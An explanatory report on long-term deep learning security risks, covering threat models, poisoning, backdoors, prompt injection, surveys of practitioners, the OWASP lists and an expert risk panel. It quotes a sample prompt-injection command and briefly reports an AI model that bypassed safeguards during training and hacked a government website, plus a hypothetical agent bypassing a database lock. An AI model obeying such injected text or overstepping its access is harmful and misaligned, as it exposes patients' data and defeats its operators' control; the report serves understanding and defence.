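# Long-term risks from deep learning and how the AI security community ranks them

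## What are the long-term risks of deep learning, and who ranks them?

Deep learning is a method of building software that learns a task from examples. It underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT, programs that read medical scans, and AI agents, which take actions such as browsing the web or running code. These systems can leak the data they learned from. Outsiders can copy them or tamper with them, criminals can use them, and an agent can do damage without being told to. People working on these problems in universities, companies and government bodies disagree about which one most deserves attention over the coming years.

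### How a deep learning system works

In deep learning, a developer supplies examples instead of writing out the rules as in conventional software, and the rules stay implicit in numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a hospital network wants a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developer collects X-rays that radiologists have labelled (the training data) and feeds them through a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network may detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. When the network gets an image wrong, the training algorithm changes the weights to reduce the error.

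*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes training as adjusting the weights ω of a network F until F(ω, X) ≈ Y, where X is the set of images and Y their correct labels. If training goes well, the network also correctly labels images it has not processed before. The finished model is, for practical purposes, the file of weights, and anyone who has that file can run and alter the model.

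A doctor at the hospital submits an X-ray (a query) to the model and receives an output, such as a 78% chance of pneumonia (an example from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026). She never handles the model's weights. An outsider with a login can also submit queries and receive outputs, and many attacks require no other access.

The X-ray reader is an example of what *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls predictive AI. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, produces new text or images. A hospital might use it to draft clinical notes. If the hospital then connects a language model to tools that let it open records, book operating rooms or send messages, it has an agent. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial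 Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that already coordinate scheduling, triage and laboratory work. The difference matters for security because a radiologist can overrule a bad X-ray reading, but an agent may act on a mistake before anyone checks.

### Threat models and security goals

Whether the hospital's model is secure depends on who is attacking it. Security specialists therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Grosse and colleagues call these knowledge, capabilities and goal.

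An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, including its weights, to black-box, where they can do little more than send queries and read the answers. Anything in between is grey-box. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how well a system withstands the worst case. An attacker's capabilities are what they can do, such as adding images to the training data, altering a scan before the model reads it, or sending queries.

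Abtahi and colleagues analyze a threat model for hospitals that assumes an attacker with modest capabilities. The attacker is an insider, such as a radiology technician, who adds images to the data collection as part of the job. This person knows roughly what kind of model the hospital runs but has no access to its code or the computers that train it. Possible motives include sabotage, harm to a particular group of patients and personal gain.

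Attacks on agents need a fuller description, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds the attacker's position and persistence. An outsider may only be able to plant text where the agent will read it, a malicious user has a legitimate account, and a supplier can tamper with a component before the hospital installs it. Any of them might attack once or continue over many sessions.

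The attacker's goals usually come under three headings that computer security used long before deep learning:

- Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Knolle and colleagues study an attacker who holds a patient's record, queries a diagnostic model with it and infers from the model's confidence whether that record was in the training data. This is membership inference. If the developer trained the model only on cancer patients, a successful guess reveals that the patient has cancer.
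- Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends. A model that someone has corrupted so that it overlooks certain tumours has lost its integrity, even if it performs well on everything else.
- Availability means that the system is there when people need it. Attackers can flood a hospital's network with traffic until its monitoring services drop out, a danger that *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* lists for connected devices.

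Specialists apply the headings differently. Grosse and colleagues file data poisoning (tampering with training data) under availability when it aims to lower overall accuracy, because a model can become too inaccurate to use. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning under both availability and integrity. They also add a heading for generative AI called "misuse violations". The older headings capture misuse poorly because a chatbot can help someone design a weapon without leaking private records or going offline.

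### Three kinds of risk

The candidates for the most serious long-term risk fall into three groups: attacks on AI systems, harm that people do with them, and harm from the systems' own behavior. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the field similarly: AI systems have become valuable targets, are changing what attackers and defenders can do, and are starting to act autonomously.

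Attacks on the hospital's system can begin before the model exists. Abtahi and colleagues open their article with a scenario, which they describe as a projection and not an incident, in which an insider slips about 250 doctored images into a training set of a million (0.025%). The resulting model misses early lung cancers more often in some demographic groups. Because the errors resemble known disparities, nobody raises an alarm, and the hospital learns the cause years later from a retrospective review. The scenario is based on experiments in which attacks succeeded with 100 to 500 poisoned samples. If a poisoned model misbehaves only when the input contains a chosen trigger, the attacker has planted a backdoor.

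Once the model is running, an attacker can alter its inputs. Changes to a scan that are small enough for a radiologist to miss can still change the model's reading. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that medical systems are vulnerable to them. The attacker can also collect the model's answers to many queries and train a copy on them (model extraction), or break into the server and take the weights (weight theft). The loss would probably be modest for one hospital's X-ray reader, but it would be more serious for a leading general-purpose model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

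The language model that drafts notes has its own weakness: it receives instructions and data through the same channel. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a command to ignore earlier instructions and list every patient diagnosed with HIV. A user could type that command, but people who run agents worry most about prompt injection in which an attacker hides it in material the model reads for another purpose. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* warns that almost any data a medical AI system processes could carry such instructions, and that a malicious browser extension would be enough to insert them.

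In misuse, the AI model works properly, and the harm comes from the intentions of the person using it. The hospital may be a victim without running any AI itself, because the model may belong to someone else. Criminals have little use for an X-ray reader, but considerable use for a general-purpose model that finds software flaws or writes convincing fraudulent emails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

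An AI system can cause harm through its own actions without anyone intending it. A hospital scheduling agent, for example, might bypass the lock on a database to finish its task. Similar things have happened outside hospitals. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an agency story published in The Straits Times in October 2026, reports that an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Security specialists have had some trouble classifying this kind of risk. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures without an adversary out of their taxonomy, though they list misaligned outputs among integrity violations. Gekker and colleagues treat agents that act against their host systems as a central concern.

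The three kinds of risk overlap. A thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards and then misuse the model, as Dan Lahav, head of the security company Pattern Labs, pointed out in a talk with Nevo (2025), *The AI Security Landscape*. If the hospital's agent sends patient files to an unknown address, the first log entries may not show whether an attacker planted an instruction or the agent went wrong by itself, and the repair depends on which of these happened.

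### The AI security community

There is no agreed membership list for this community, and the name is fairly new. Early work, as Gekker and colleagues recount, concentrated on fooling image classifiers and poisoning data. The scope grew from 2020 onwards with large language models, and now takes in guarding model weights, measuring whether models make cyberattacks easier, and containing agents that might act maliciously. Lahav remarked in February 2025 that anyone who typed "AI security" into Wikipedia got a suggestion for airport security. (He and Nevo are also among the authors of *AI Security Priorities*, so the two sources should count as one school of thought.)

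Machine learning security researchers, many of them in universities, invent and publish attacks and defences. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Researchers in this field organise their lists by technique and usually study the model or the process that produced it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) objects that a successful attack on a model does not always show whether the attacker has penetrated the larger system around it.

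Corporate security teams have to defend that larger system. They treat the model as one component among many, often bought from a supplier, and want a checklist they can apply alongside their other duties. Two widely used resources meet this need. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, lists the top ten machine learning risks, and the research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics attackers use against AI systems.

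Security staff at the companies that develop leading models probably rank weight theft high. Gekker and colleagues write that model weights now represent billions of dollars of research and development, and that foreign intelligence services want them. Lahav cited an estimate from people in the intelligence world that China directly employs more than 100,000 hackers. That figure is second-hand, but it gives a sense of the threat these staff believe they face. Many of the developers are young companies, and they cannot keep their models offline because customers use them over the internet.

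Government institutes are accountable for harm to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) names cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its most serious concerns. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published five priority threats in September 2026. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, they are cyberattacks, democratic instability, AI misalignment, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. The list does not include privacy leakage or model theft.

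The employer does not explain everything, however. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) wrote *Securing AI Systems* for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is also a government body. Their guide sets out eleven types of attack and matches them to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It reads like a researcher's list because it is meant to explain attacks to people who must defend against them. People also collaborate across these groups. The NIST taxonomy, for example, has authors from a university, the network company Cisco and the British institute.

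People's jobs affect how they rank a risk such as membership inference against the hospital's X-ray reader. A researcher may see a publishable result, while the hospital's security officer sees a breach of patient privacy and a possible investigation. Someone guarding the weights of a frontier model would probably rank it well below espionage, and an official worried about biological weapons might not list it at all. They could all be right about the technical facts. Commercial interest also plays a part. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells the kind of testing and auditing that their agenda recommends.

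### What "long-term" means

Few of these sources look beyond five years. The expert panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* assessed risks for the period from 2025 to 2030, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses future capabilities up to 2030. Lahav and Nevo looked for the field's top projects for the next five years. The Turing Institute thinks catastrophe is possible in the "short to medium term" and that AI better than humans at every cognitive task could arrive within five years.

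Some warnings concern a much shorter timescale. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that models capable of enabling highly sophisticated cyberattacks could emerge within months, according to Anadolu's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. On 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns were a precaution, but they make the Five Eyes' timescale look reasonable.

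A risk can therefore be present today and still be long-term for planning purposes, if specialists expect it to grow or if defences against it take years to build. Cyber misuse meets the first condition, since AISI has found some cyber capabilities doubling roughly every eight months, according to Anadolu. Adversarial examples and poisoning meet the second. Much of modern cryptography has been proved secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine learning algorithms in common use have no such proofs. Most defences are adopted because they seem to work, and the next discovery may defeat them. Weight theft also meets the second condition, since one proposed remedy is tamper-resistant hardware that engineers have yet to design and build.

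Defenders may also not learn of an attack until long after it starts. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly need 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning, and sometimes years. Nevo gave an older example from espionage. In 1985 the researcher Van Eck published a way to read information from the electromagnetic radiation that digital equipment gives off, a technique states had been using since the Second World War.

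## Which risks do practitioners name?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, people who run or defend company systems often rank leaks of confidential data through AI tools at or near the top of their concerns. Concern about agents with too much access has also grown quickly. Few people mention poisoning or adversarial examples unprompted, but both ranked near the top in one of the largest surveys. Practitioners disagree about some of this, but much of the difference in their answers comes from who responded and what the surveyors asked.

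### An early survey of model builders

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, put 32 questions to 139 people who worked with machine learning, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists. Only about a third reported any knowledge of security. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups, so the sample is not random. (Grosse and others later ran a study of 271 practitioners, which compares real systems with the ones researchers attack.)

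The researchers began with an open question about "the most pressing security challenges" in respondents' daily work, before mentioning any particular attack. They sorted the replies by topic. Data came up 52 times, often in phrases as vague as "data security", and ordinary security problems such as access control came up 35 times. Attacks on machine learning came up 21 times, including seven mentions of poisoning, three of adversarial examples and one of model extraction.

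The next question was "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, but when they described the worst case, only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. The others gave too little detail to classify, or reported data breaches, botnets and intruders who had used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Two of the five cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the people reporting them doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The clearest case was data poisoning by hand. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

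The rate in industry may have been higher, since up to 35 of the 139 respondents may have been academics with no industry experience. But about half of the respondents rated their risk of attack over the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

Grosse and colleagues then described several attacks without naming them and asked, "Do you consider the following threat scenario relevant in your work?" Poisoning received the highest ratings, but it was always shown first, and the researchers suspect that people got tired and rated the later attacks lower. As a check, they included a made-up attack in which doctored training data deletes the model after training. Most people rated it low, but some called it highly relevant, which is a reason for caution about any survey in which people only tick boxes.

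In their written explanations, people who dismissed poisoning most often said that no outsider could reach their training data (14 replies). One company, for example, trained its model on its own clinical studies. Lack of access was also the most common reason for dismissing adversarial examples, and several people doubted that anyone would bother with them. On membership inference, ten replies said that the attack did not fit the way the company used its model, and nine said that the data were not sensitive. On model extraction, seven said that outsiders could not query the model, and three said that they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon be worthless.

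Most of these reasons are good, but each applies only to a particular system at a particular time. A company that opens its model to customers can no longer rely on outsiders having no access, and one that starts training on public data loses its protection against poisoning. Five people mistakenly dismissed adversarial examples because their training data was of high quality, but the attack alters the inputs to a trained model, not its training data.

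Practitioners who were worried mainly cited the consequences of an attack. They most often named a data breach for membership inference (21 replies) and the loss of intellectual property for model extraction, followed by general harm to the business and profit for a competitor.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Respondents to more recent surveys are mostly security staff and executives, many of whom protect companies that use AI tools but don't build them. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026 and published the results in Loukides's *The State of AI Security* (2026). The questionnaire appears to be O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which opens with the question "Are you involved with cybersecurity as part of your job?", so respondents did not have to be AI specialists.

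*Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 49% of respondents named data leaking through commercial AI tools as a main concern, and the same share named staff who trust unchecked AI output. Respondents could name more than one concern. About a quarter named AI-generated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), although 55% had encountered it in the past year, more than any other AI-related attack. Only 11% named prompt injection. Mike Loukides, who runs content strategy at O'Reilly, thinks that figure is too low and cites research in which roughly one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text written to fool AI.

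The leaks these people have in mind don't require an attacker. They happen when, for example, an employee pastes a contract or a patient's notes into a chatbot, which sends the text outside the company. More than half of the respondents said that co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into tools the company had not approved. At companies with a comprehensive policy on AI use, 17% of respondents called the practice widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. A basic policy seems to make very little difference, since the figure was about the same at companies with no policy.

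When O'Reilly asked about agents, the top worry was agents with excessive permissions or no obvious owner, followed by poor monitoring. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might use a password that also opens patient records, and if it started deleting appointments, staff might not know who should switch it off. Loukides adds that login systems are designed for identities that stay the same over time, but agents hand work to other agents and models.

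More than 300 security professionals gave a similar answer in a survey that began in July 2026. Of the parts of an AI system, they most often worried about the material an agent works from (prompts, retrieved documents and memory) and the credentials it acts with, according to Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. Both were among the parts least likely to have their own security controls.

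PwC's survey is much larger, and attacks on AI systems rank far higher in it. The firm questioned 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the security and technology executives placed attacks on AI systems among their top five gaps in preparedness, ahead of every other threat. PwC also asked some of the leaders about AI-enabled attacks, and more than half of that group put the same three in their top five: botnets (networks of hijacked computers) directed by AI, adversarial attacks and data poisoning. The category oddly combines botnets, which use AI as a tool, with two kinds of attack that target AI systems.

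The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 people in 92 countries in August and September 2025, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. Computer Weekly's *Business leaders see AI risks and fraud outpacing ransomware, says WEF* reports that, when it came to AI, the share most concerned about data leaks rose from 22% in the previous edition to 34%, while the share most concerned about attackers' growing capabilities fell from 47% to 29%. If each respondent chose one answer, as the phrasing suggests, a rise in one share had to lower another, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that people had become less worried about attackers. In the same survey, 87% thought that risks from AI had increased over the past year. The survey is more than a year old.

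Bitdefender, a security software company, surveyed more than 1,200 professionals in six countries and got a different ranking. They most often named malware that uses AI to keep rewriting itself (55.9%), according to SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026). Leaks of sensitive data into public language models came second (53.5%), and AI techniques for evading the software that protects individual computers came third (52.5%). The differences are too small for the order to mean much.

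### The OWASP Top 10 lists

OWASP publishes ranked lists of risks for developers, and its list for applications built on large language models is in its third version. Hundreds of practitioners voted on the order of the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition came out in early August, and for it the project's leaders gave the vote 75% of the weight and a record of real incidents 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). They collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

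| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text, images or audio that the model reads change its behaviour against the developer's wishes |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A component from outside is faulty or malicious |
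| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or with later fine-tuning |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Excessive requests run up costs, stop the service or copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong but convincing answer leads to a bad decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders obtain instructions or other material that the developer meant to hide |
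| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store of documents that the model searches has security flaws |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

Sensitive information disclosure ranked about the same in the vote and the incident data. Both also supported a higher place for excessive agency, because agents were causing much of the recorded damage. The rankings differed sharply on prompt injection, which would not have made the list based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach public databases.

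That is plausible, but a low count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims failed to notice or report them. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, and prompt injection was among the most common types. This is weak evidence of under-reporting, because Lakera sells protection against prompt injection.

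Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. An agent with access to live systems could act on the same mistake before any engineer looked at it. O'Reilly's respondents put unchecked output level with data leaks, which seems closer to the incident record than the OWASP vote. However, misinformation's high rank among incidents may partly reflect the choice of databases. OWASP took some of its incidents from a database of harm done by AI, where wrong answers might appear whether or not anyone attacked the system.

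The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications has no separate entry for model theft. It lists copying a model through repeated queries under "unbounded consumption", along with attacks that run up a company's computing bill. An application developer may find that reasonable, since the model usually belongs to a supplier, but the supplier would probably want a separate entry.

OWASP's GenAI Security Project published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025 for use in 2026. The language model list treats the model as a component of an application, such as one that drafts a hospital's clinical notes. The agentic list applies once the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere, as the hospital's scheduling agent can. John Sotiropoulos, one of the agentic list's leaders, described the guidance at its release as grounded in real attacks.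 The older list's entry on excessive agency refers to the new list, and a company with agents needs both.

### Why the lists disagree

Practitioners' jobs partly explain which risks they name. In the World Economic Forum's survey, reported by Computer Weekly, security chiefs, who have to restore systems after a ransomware attack, still ranked ransomware as their leading concern, while chief executives thought more about the wider business effects of cybercrime. NetFoundry, which sells secure networking, found a similar split over the infrastructure that AI runs on. According to Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026), 60% of chief technology officers, who build and operate that infrastructure, called its security a key issue, compared with 41% of security chiefs.

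Differences in respondents' jobs probably also explain why OWASP's voters ranked prompt injection first while only 11% of O'Reilly's respondents named it. The voters were ranking risks to applications built on language models, where hostile text is a constant problem. O'Reilly's respondents work in security generally, and many have probably spent more time on what colleagues paste into chatbots. However, job title does not have a consistent effect. Grosse and colleagues found no significant difference in concern between technical and non-technical staff. People at IT security companies did rate backdoors, adversarial examples and membership inference as more relevant than other respondents did, but only 15 respondents worked at such companies.

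Question wording matters at least as much. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 92% of security leaders were "concerned" about the security implications of AI agents. It is easy to agree that one is concerned, and a question that makes people choose their main worries will produce lower figures even if everyone holds the same opinions. Darktrace's 92% and O'Reilly's 49% are therefore not directly comparable.

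Surveys also divide the risks into different categories. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the hospital's agent follows it and emails patient files to a stranger. A respondent thinking of this case could correctly tick prompt injection, data leakage or excessive permissions. Zeltser's survey, which asked about parts of the system, would record it under the material the agent reads or under its credentials. Some of the fall in one category and rise in another may therefore come from differences in labeling.

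Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022) and found that interviewees often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. Someone might start describing an adversarial example and end up talking about cryptographic keys. The interviews are old and few, but they suggest that a survey's figure for "data security" covers several different fears.

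Familiarity with a threat can raise or lower concern about it. Loukides suspects that few people worry about AI phishing because staff get regular training on it and filters catch much of it before they see it. People who have a routine for a threat may stop listing it, even if it still does damage. Technical knowledge seems to raise concern. In the 139-practitioner survey, people who had studied attacks on machine learning rated every real attack as more relevant than the others did, but not the invented one. The researchers could not tell whether knowledge had made people worry or worry had led them to learn more. Having already experienced a circumvention made no significant difference to people's concern.

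Questions about worry, experience and readiness measure different things, so their answers can differ without contradicting each other. AI phishing is common, and many companies have defences against it. Attacks on AI systems are much rarer in the available records, but a company that has never practised for one may well call it a gap in preparedness. The executives PwC surveyed could therefore rank such an attack first without thinking it likely. PwC's question is useful for deciding what to rehearse, but the answers are a poor guide to what will probably happen next year.

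Survey answers about past attacks depend on which incidents respondents count. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026, and 78% reported attacks that used AI. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, explains in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) that 45% had confirmed the use of AI and 33% only suspected it. He counts one of his own cases as suspected. The intruders moved very fast and used neatly commented scripts, which his team judged to be AI-written without finding proof. Similarly, the 17.3% in the 139-practitioner survey fell to 3.6% once the researchers read the descriptions.

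### Who sells services in this field

Most of these surveys come from organisations that earn money from security. O'Reilly and SANS sell training, PwC sells consulting, and Bitdefender, Darktrace, NetFoundry and Lakera sell security products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a survey on managing AI agents that the security company Token Security commissioned. The World Economic Forum is a membership organisation for large companies, and even the 139-practitioner survey has an author at QuantPi, a company that tests AI systems.

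OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes its lists for free, but it depends on the industry for sponsorship and expertise. It announced its first sponsors with the 2025 edition, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) added the security vendors F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. Steve Wilson, who founded the language model list, is a senior executive at the security company Exabeam. The project also publishes a directory of AI security products. Many of the people who know these attacks best work for vendors, so it would be hard to compile the list without them.

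The figures are not necessarily false, since a seller has more influence over a survey's questions than over the answers. Bitdefender's products are meant to stop the threat ranked third in its survey, attacks that get past endpoint protection. In Darktrace's survey, 96% said that defensive AI, which Darktrace sells, significantly improved their security. Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable than its headline figures. NetFoundry had an interest in making infrastructure look worrying, but that interest applied equally to the technology officers and the security chiefs, so it does not explain the 19-point gap between them.

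## How do experts weigh likelihood against severity?

A security officer who ranks leaks through chatbots above poisoned training data is judging both how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Surveys such as O'Reilly's record only the combined result. Some companies judge the two separately, scoring each risk from 1 to 5 on likelihood and on severity, then multiplying the scores. A hospital might give patient notes pasted into a chatbot 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and a poisoned X-ray reader 2 and 4, so both risks score 8. The method also allows only one severity score per risk, although pasted notes could embarrass one patient or expose a million.

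In June 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech and Australia's University of Queensland published a more careful attempt to weigh likelihood against severity. They asked 272 experts to assign probabilities to five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. MIT's list includes security problems alongside dangers that security surveys usually leave out, such as discrimination and the environmental damage of data centres.

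### How the panel worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group. Reading other people's reasons also exposes cases where two experts disagree only because they understood a definition differently. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts received charts of the panel's ratings, the original comments and summaries of those comments. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

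To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They came from 37 countries. University staff were the largest group (102 people), and only nine worked at leading AI companies. Experts chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, and on average they rated more than eight, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Attacks on AI systems had 103 raters and loss of privacy had 106.

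For each risk, MIT FutureTech asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their present practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

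The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below. The others include damage to infrastructure, the environment, civil rights and democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
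| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A breach affecting up to 1,000 identifiable people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | A breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | A breach affecting more than 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or the global loss of privacy |

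### Turning the points into a ranking

The researchers ranked the risks by expected severity, which is the average level of harm after weighting each level by its probability. If p₁ is the probability of level 1, p₂ the probability of level 2 and so on, then

expected severity = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for severity levels 1 to 5. Its expected severity, the sum of each level times its probability, is 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55, about midway between minor (2) and substantial (3).

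An average can hide large differences in the worst outcomes. The table below compares that example with two invented risks that have the same expected severity. One steadily causes minor harm but never a disaster, while the other usually causes no harm but has a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Expected severity | Level 3 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
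| Worked example | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.55 | 50% |
| Steady nuisance | 0% | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 2.55 | 55% |
| Rare disaster | 45% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 2.55 | 45% |

MIT FutureTech also charts the combined probability of levels 3, 4 and 5, which it calls a tail probability, meaning the chance of an outcome at the bad end of the range. But level 3 begins at a single casualty or a loss of $1 million, so this measure ranks frequent, smaller harms as worse than rare disasters.

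The numbering of the levels adds to the problem because the numbers rise in equal steps, while each level from 3 upwards starts at a loss at least 100 times that of the level below. If every outcome costs only the minimum for its level, the steady nuisance has an expected loss of about $550,000, the worked example about $5 billion and the rare disaster about $20 billion, even though all three score 2.55. A hospital budgeting for next year's data breaches might reasonably rank risks by the chance of substantial harm, but a government that wants to avoid disasters should look at the probability of level 5.

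### What the panel found

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual. The last two columns give the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, without and with mitigation.

| Risk | What it covers | Expected severity | Catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI abilities such as deception, hacking or weapon design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
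| Weapons and cyberattacks | People deliberately using AI to attack computers, build weapons or cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | AI concentrating power and wealth in few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | AI spreading errors that nobody intended | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

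The order of the five risks by expected severity means very little, because only 0.05 separates the highest score from the lowest. A panel could close that gap by moving 5 of its 100 points down one level. The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie on expected severity, but the panel thought dangerous capabilities were about five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe.

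The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, and most of them overlap heavily. They do not account for the possibility that experts of this kind are wrong as a group.

A ranking by probability of catastrophe would change the top five. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives environmental harm a 17% probability and governance failure 14%, both above false information. AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, was also at about 17%. Of the 24 risks, 18 were rated at 10% or higher.

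The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools to national programmes for autonomous weapons, so it is not a forecast about hacking alone. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* quotes an expert who believed that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Peter Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, put more emphasis on hacking. He told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that modern infrastructure depends on software and that AI's coding and hacking abilities are among those growing fastest. The panel's figure does not show how much each of these concerns contributed to it.

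### Where privacy and attacks on AI systems rank

Two of the 24 categories cover most attacks on AI systems. "Loss of privacy" includes models that memorise and leak personal data, models that infer private facts, and the loss of confidential intellectual property. "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers flaws in AI systems, their hardware and the tools used to build them, so it would include poisoning, prompt injection and weight theft.

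Neither category is in the top five, so each has an expected severity no higher than 3.44. With mitigation, the panel's probability of catastrophe for each lies between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others stayed above 10%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* shows the full distribution for every risk.

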